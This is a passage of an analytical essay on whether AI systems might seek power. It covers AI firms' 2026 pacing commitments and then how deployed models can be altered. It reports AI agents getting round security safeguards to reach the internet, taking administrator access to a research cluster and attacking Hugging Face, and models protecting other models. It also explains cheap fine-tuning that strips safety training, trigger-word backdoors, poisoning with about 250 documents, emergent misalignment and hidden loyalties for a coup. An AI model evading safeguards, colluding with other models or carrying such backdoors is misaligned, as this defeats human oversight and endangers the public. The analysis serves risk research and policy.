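Some of the best evidence for this worry comes from Anthropic. From 2023, its voluntary safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a pledge not to train or release models that could cause catastrophes unless adequate safeguards were in place. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if one developer paused and the others carried on. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) also cites capability thresholds that proved hard to measure and a political climate hostile to regulation.

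The change was smaller than it sounds. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that an escape clause already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them, and that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Others took the pledge more literally. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant writes that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Anthropic concedes that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge because of competition it expected later.

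Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead, or if all its frontier competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. In the two-firm example, the second promise is like keeping human approval as long as the rival does. If both firms made that promise and could check on each other, both could keep earning 3. But if both had already delegated, each could keep its promise while waiting for the other to restore human approval first, and both would keep earning 2. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's old policy started from strong safeguards and allowed exceptions, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them only if others do more or Anthropic has a clear lead.

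Meanwhile, Anthropic was delegating more of its own work to Claude. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervise this work. The figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, but even half that share would be a large change in six months at a company that worries publicly about losing control of AI.

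Some of the people involved may not mind ceding power to machines. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) mentions an Axios report that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. That would be an exception to premise 1. Others hotly contest the idea, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has rejected it and disputed the report.

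The best evidence against the worry is that both leading companies slowed down in 2026, although the two-firm example suggests neither would do so alone. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models after another of its models got around security safeguards to reach the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said this pause hurt it competitively.

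That month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. He links the phrase to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of leading AI companies. Such a letter suggests that many of the people building AI would welcome a slower race, but signing it requires no sacrifice from their employers.

Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In the two-firm example, such evaluators would let each firm see whether the other was keeping human approval.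 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed the call to slow down, but thought companies were more likely to withhold new abilities from the public than to slow their research.

Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. But the White House later signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

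On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, and no incident had forced the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for a federal law and describes the company's voluntary steps towards them. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to working on safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued. OpenAI's leaders responded the same day by proposing limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and common standards so that careful companies don't lose out to reckless ones.

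Anthropic's delay was more than a gesture, but it probably hurt the company less than it would have hurt one that was behind. Karpf (2026) had written in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the race. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制* reports that its share price rose 16% on the day of the announcement. A broker also recommended the shares that day and they joined an MSCI index, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI's earlier pledges had worried some startup customers.

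Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Eleven other companies have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's since 2023, and OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators. But Williams and Freund worry that other companies will also follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments.

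Amodei's proposals show how far a company will go by itself. Anthropic is adopting a trial 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. He wants the law to start by requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. As of early December, the longer wait was still a proposal.

### Making firms pay, and taking power back

A defender of premise 4 can object that firms are usually among the first to suffer when they lose control of their own agents. They may lose data, customers and months of work, as OpenAI found. In the two-firm example, this harm is why a firm gains only 1 from delegating instead of 1.5.

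But a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a decision has one chance in a thousand of causing $100 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $100 billion. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it went public in November. A company of that size would expect to lose at most $1.5 billion from the decision, or 1.5% of the expected damage. The decision could therefore be in the company's interest even for a fairly modest profit.

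Liability can make firms pay for more of the harm they cause. UA.News reports that Amodei wants companies to remain liable for damage even if they have followed the new rules. In the two-firm example, a firm that had to pay for the 0.5 of risk it imposes on its rival would still gain 0.5 by delegating. If each delegation also did more than 0.5 of harm to the public and the firm had to pay for that too, it would keep human approval. Liability could work when a victim can identify who caused the harm, as Hugging Face could. But no court could work out which firm's delegation had made citizens lose their influence over the state, and a lawsuit after a large enough catastrophe would come too late.

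Regulators can act before anyone is harmed, by requiring human approval or limiting how fast companies develop their most capable models. Companies may be unable to agree on such a limit themselves, because an agreement between competitors might break the law against cartels. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

But rules must cover every serious competitor, including those abroad, and the regulated companies will try to influence the rules. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that suit it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies' influence on regulation to grow as the companies get richer. The economist Alex Tabarrok is more hopeful, because he thinks business loses power over an issue as the public starts to care about it, and AI regulation has become a very public issue.

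People can also reverse a bad decision to delegate. A firm whose agents misbehave can require human approval again, and OpenAI did something similar on a large scale. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI's September pause also covered running its most capable models with tools, so the company temporarily gave up much of what its best agents could do.

That is good evidence that delegation is reversible while it is recent. But when both firms in the example have delegated, if only one restores approval, its earnings fall from 2 to 1, so the pressure that led it to delegate also discourages it from going back. Hendrycks adds that agents may by then be running power grids and financial systems that people can't do without. Going back also depends on having people who can do the work. OpenAI still had its human researchers in September, but a firm that had stopped hiring and training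 people for those jobs might need years to replace its agents, while its rivals kept using theirs.

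## Hacking: changing a model after it has been released

Premise 5 is that a released system stays as it was released. This is literally false of nearly every AI product, because companies keep updating their models and the models' instructions. The argument from intentions only needs a weaker claim, that nobody turns a safe system into a power-seeking one after its developers have finished checking it. Hendrycks and Mazeika give a reason to doubt even that. They say hackable AI systems are not safe, because hackers could direct them to malicious ends. Even if a developer chose the right aims and caught every mistake, somebody else could undo that work.

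A modified model can be dangerous without seeking power, though. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes researchers who in 2022 took an AI system for designing non-toxic drugs and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. This small change made a medical tool extremely dangerous, but the tool was still doing what its new users wanted and did not seek power.

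### What people can change, and who can change it

A deployed model is more than its weights, and each part is open to different people.

| Part | Effect of changing it | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Changes behaviour in every task that copy does | Anyone with a copy, employees, and customers if the company offers retraining |
| Training data for updates | Changes the next version | Anyone whose web pages or examples end up in the data |
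| System prompt | Changes the standing instructions for every user at once | Employees, or intruders in the company's network |
| Tools and permissions | Changes what the model can do | The organisation running it, or intruders there |
| Inputs, such as emails and web pages | Usually changes one task | Anyone whose text the model reads |

An attacker might be a criminal, a disgruntled employee, a state or another AI system. AI agents have attacked Hugging Face, for example, although they were looking for information about a test, not for models to alter.

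Altering a model is different from stealing, misusing or misleading it. Copying the weights doesn't change the model unless the thief then retrains it. Asking an unaltered model to write a fraudulent email is misusing it, and feeding it a forged invoice is misleading it. The difference matters for premise 5 because a developer can test in advance how a model responds to misuse and forgeries, but can't test an altered version that doesn't exist yet.

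### Retraining a model for less than a dollar

Developers work hard to train models to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that very little retraining could undo this work. They gave two models 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of prohibited use, and had GPT-4 score each response for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of responses that scored 5 before and after retraining.

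| Retraining data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of an obedient character, with no harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |

The starting rates differ because each test used its own system prompt. Customers could do this to GPT-3.5 Turbo without breaking into OpenAI, by uploading examples to its retraining service. Retraining on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The last row is in some ways the hardest to reconcile with premise 5, because a customer who only wanted a more useful assistant could have weakened the model's safety training without noticing.

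Defences helped only partly. OpenAI's checks on uploaded data flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. When the researchers mixed in 100 examples of a model refusing harmful requests, the rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still more than ten times the original model's rate. They also made a version that misbehaved only when a request contained certain trigger words. Its rate was 4.2% without the words and 63.3% with them, so it would have looked nearly safe to an inspector who didn't know the words.

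These are old models, and Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about the problem before they published, so retraining services may be much better protected now. But once a company has published a model's weights, it can't screen the data people use to retrain it. Meta's guide to Llama 2 suggested that developers retrain it for their own products. So the developer's own choice makes premise 5 false for openly released models, without any hacking.

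The retrained models still weren't seeking power. They had become more obedient, which is close to what LeCun wants from a machine, except that they would obey anyone who used them.

### Retraining that changes more than the hacker meant

Retraining can also change a model's behaviour in ways that the training examples don't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment*, the paper that named this phenomenon, Betley and colleagues (2025) retrained language models on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user about the flaws. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the models then gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans, although the coding examples had expressed no view on that.

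Emergent misalignment differs from the failure in the table. A model with it may still refuse a direct request for something harmful, yet express hostile views unprompted in an ordinary conversation. Later researchers produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. It appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and in one case a tiny addition to the weights was enough to cause it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports a similar effect from steering a model's internal activity while it runs. If so, someone who controls the computer may not need to retrain the model to misalign it.

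A hacker might hope to get the insecure code without the opinions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules to see whether a model could learn a narrow bad habit and stay better behaved elsewhere. They found no strong case where a model learned the habit equally well but behaved better elsewhere. Some questions drew much worse answers than others. A model's internal activity before retraining helped predict how it would answer particular questions afterwards, which might let developers find weak spots early.

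This result matters more for the argument from intentions than the cheap removal of refusals does. Somebody who alters a model to plant flaws in a competitor's software may end up with a model whose wider attitudes neither the developer nor the hacker chose. But stating a view about enslaving humans is very different from acting on it, and these experiments mostly measured answers. Jose and Stastny's tests of models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks come closer to measuring action, because some offered the models a chance to frame a manager or blackmail someone, though these were also simulations.

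### Poisoned documents

An attacker who can't access a model's weights may still be able to tamper with the text used to train a later version. Developers collect much of that text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training text, often 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents trained a model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain trigger phrase and to behave normally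 otherwise.

With 100 documents the attack didn't work. With 250 it worked on every size of model, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models read) out of 260 billion:

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

Under the old assumption that an attacker must control 0.1% of the training data, poisoning that model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could write 250 web pages in a weekend.

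The researchers also poisoned a later stage of training, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. This time they tried to produce a model that refuses harmful requests unless the trigger phrase is present, which is closer to what a real attacker might want. With Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's retraining service.

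None of this is a working attack on a commercial product. Gibberish is easy to teach, and the researchers didn't test anything as complicated as an agent that carries out a plan when it sees a signal. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They also didn't show that poisoning from the first stage of training would survive realistic safety training. And they point out that the attacker has to act first, so the developer can inspect both the data and the finished model afterwards. But the result contradicts the reassuring idea that models become harder to poison as they get bigger.

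Poisoning alters a model before release, but it still bears on premise 5 because the updates customers receive are new versions trained on new data. A company that carefully chose a safe product may end up running a poisoned version after an update.

### Hidden loyalties

Hendrycks and Mazeika call a model with a concealed trigger a *trojan*. They imagine an agent that behaves normally until it receives a secret instruction, then carries out a coherent and destructive series of actions. They list tampering with weights and poisoning data as ways to create a trojan.

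A model might also have a *hidden loyalty*, secretly advancing the interests of one person or group while appearing to serve its users. Tom Davidson and colleagues discuss this in a 2025 report on how a small group could use AI to stage a coup. Suppose an executive at an AI company arranges for its models to favour him. The company sells them to banks, ministries and the army, where they work well for years. When he later tries to seize power, the models help him by delaying warnings, disabling equipment or obeying him instead of the army's commanders.

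An insider, such as an executive, has advantages over an outside hacker. He may be able to influence both the training and the tests meant to detect tampering. If the company uses its current models to help train the next ones, a model loyal to him could pass that loyalty on, so he wouldn't have to tamper with every version himself.

He would still need a secretly loyal model that recognises when to help him and behaves normally the rest of the time, including in tests it has never seen. That is much harder to create than a trigger for gibberish, and none of the experiments above produced anything like it. A cruder version, a model that obeys whoever has a password, is closer to what they did produce, but a password can leak.

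A successful coup of this kind would put a human in charge, so it isn't an obvious case of power passing to machines. The plotter doesn't intend to cede power, but he has to trust the system a great deal. He can't ask many people to check it without revealing the plot, and during the coup he may give it access that no legitimate owner would. If its loyalty to him turned out to be shallow, he would have given a misaligned system its best opportunity to take power. If the system gave the power back to him as planned, that would at least be evidence that he had aligned it well with himself.

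### What somebody did to Grok

The best-documented alteration of a major product was a much cruder one involving the system prompt. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. According to Newsday (2025), the computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show and asked whether it was true, and Grok replied by discussing attacks on white farmers.

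xAI said an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" at 3:15 on a Wednesday morning, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident". xAI had reversed the change within about a day, then promised to publish Grok's system prompts and add checks so that employees couldn't edit them without review.

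A similar incident had occurred in February, when Grok received an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who hadn't asked anyone for confirmation. The promised changes didn't end the trouble. In July, after further changes to its instructions, Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from the prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

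If xAI's account of the May incident is right, one employee changed how a widely used model behaved for all its users without altering its weights. People noticed quickly because the change was clumsy. Golbeck thought that whoever made it had meant the response to appear much less often. An instruction that affected only questions about one election or one company's shares might have gone unnoticed for months.

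But Grok gained nothing from this. The employee may have gained some influence, since their opinion reached a large audience for a day.

### Protecting the weights

Stealing the weights is the most serious kind of break-in, because the developer can't undo it. xAI could correct Grok's prompt in a day, but it would have had no control over a stolen copy running on someone else's machines, and the thief could have retrained that copy repeatedly.

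In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* for the research organisation RAND. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive was one of the co-authors, says that the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights. It also defines five security levels according to the kind of attacker a company could probably stop:

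| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable state agencies |

The top security level is extremely demanding. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes attackers with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public. It is the first revision of a detailed standard for that level, so in 2026 people were still working out what a company would have to do to reach it.

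Outsiders can't easily tell how close the leading companies are to keeping out the best-equipped states, partly because describing defences in detail would help attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, even though they were neither insiders with a plan nor a foreign intelligence service. The cluster may not have held the weights of any important model, but a company that has trouble confining its own software probably can't yet keep out those states.

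Securing a model's weights also doesn't protect the know-how used to build it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to attack this know-how. Some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A rival who learned it could build a dangerous model instead of altering someone else's.

### Would a hacked model seek power?

So people can change a model after release, sometimes very cheaply. But the changed model won't necessarily seek power. Normally, it will serve the hacker. A criminal who retrains a model to write convincing scams wants the money himself, and doesn't want to be ruled by the model any more than its developer did. Zador and LeCun could describe this as another case of a machine that remains under human command, though not its developer's.

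Whether a hacked model counts as power-seeking depends partly on how the term is defined. If a thief steals an agent and uses it to break into banks, the agent gains power that its developers never intended, but that the thief, who is now its user, did. It seems more useful to call this misuse, and to keep "power-seeking" for a hacked model that goes after power the *hacker* didn't intend either. That could happen in at least three ways.

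Most simply, the hacker could give the model an open-ended goal. Stealing $10,000 from one account has an end point, but making as much money as possible doesn't, so more access and staying switched on would always help. The anonymous user behind ChaosGPT went further and asked for world domination outright.

A hacker might also leave a model's goal alone and remove the restraints on how it pursues that goal. Carlsmith's inequality for when an agent should try to gain power shows why that can be enough to make a model seek power. Suppose an agent with some ordinary task values a successful attempt at 95, a failed one at 80 and the best harmless alternative at 90. If its dislike of the steps involved takes 10 off the value of success, even certain success is worth only 85, so the agent never tries. If somebody trains the dislike away but leaves the goal unchanged, an attempt is worthwhile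 whenever its chance of success is above two thirds.

The third way is by accident, as with emergent misalignment, when the hacker trains in one bad habit and gets others with it.

It is unclear how often removing restraints would have this effect. Qi and colleagues removed a model's reluctance to help people do harm, but its reluctance to take access that nobody offered it might be separate and could survive. Researchers could test this by retraining an agent to comply with harmful requests, then giving it a harmless job that would go faster with somebody else's password. If it took the password more often than the original agent did, the retraining would have produced a tendency to seek power as well as a willingness to obey.

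There is some reason to expect trouble, because the hacker, like the developer in premise 3, will get the system he wants only if he chooses its aims correctly or catches his mistakes. OpenAI has safety teams, outside testers and months of evaluations, and it still trained an agent that attacked another company. A hacker who spends twenty cents on retraining, and doesn't much care what else the model does as long as it makes him money, will catch far fewer mistakes.

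### One altered copy among many

Even if a hacked model did seek power, it would be one copy among many unaltered ones. A thief may have far fewer computers to run the model on than its developer does. The unaltered copies are just as clever and could help people find the rogue one, freeze its accounts and repair what it broke. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves hope that AI systems able to cooperate will help restrain those that seek power. If the concern is a takeover of the whole world, this is probably the best reply a defender of premise 5 has.

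It doesn't save the premise itself, because with enough copies somebody will almost certainly alter one. If $n$ organisations each run a copy and each has an independent chance $q$ of somebody altering it in a given year, the chance of at least one alteration is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If each of 10,000 organisations has a one in 10,000 chance of making a bad copy, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. With 50,000 organisations it is over 99%. People who make the reply about unaltered copies accept this but argue that one bad copy doesn't matter much.

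Whether a hacked model matters depends on whether attack or defence is easier. In finance, where banks can reverse payments and close accounts, a thousand honest systems may well be able to stop a dishonest one. Defence is harder in biology. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that half of Europeans and a quarter of Americans caught omicron, a variant of COVID-19, within 100 days of its detection. If a hacked model helped to release a worse virus, the unaltered copies could help to design a vaccine, but they couldn't undo the infections that had already happened.

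The reply also depends on the other copies being unaltered and on our side. The change to Grok's prompt affected every conversation at once, and a poisoned document affects every copy of a model trained on it. Copies with the same hidden trigger could all change sides on the same day. Even unaltered copies may not resist. Nobody had tampered with the agents that joined the Hugging Face attack, or with the models that protected other models in the peer-preservation experiments.

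Having models from several companies monitor one another would help, since a change to one company's prompt or weights wouldn't affect the other companies' models. It would protect less against poisoned web pages, because companies that collect text from the same public web may all have trained on the same poisoned pages.
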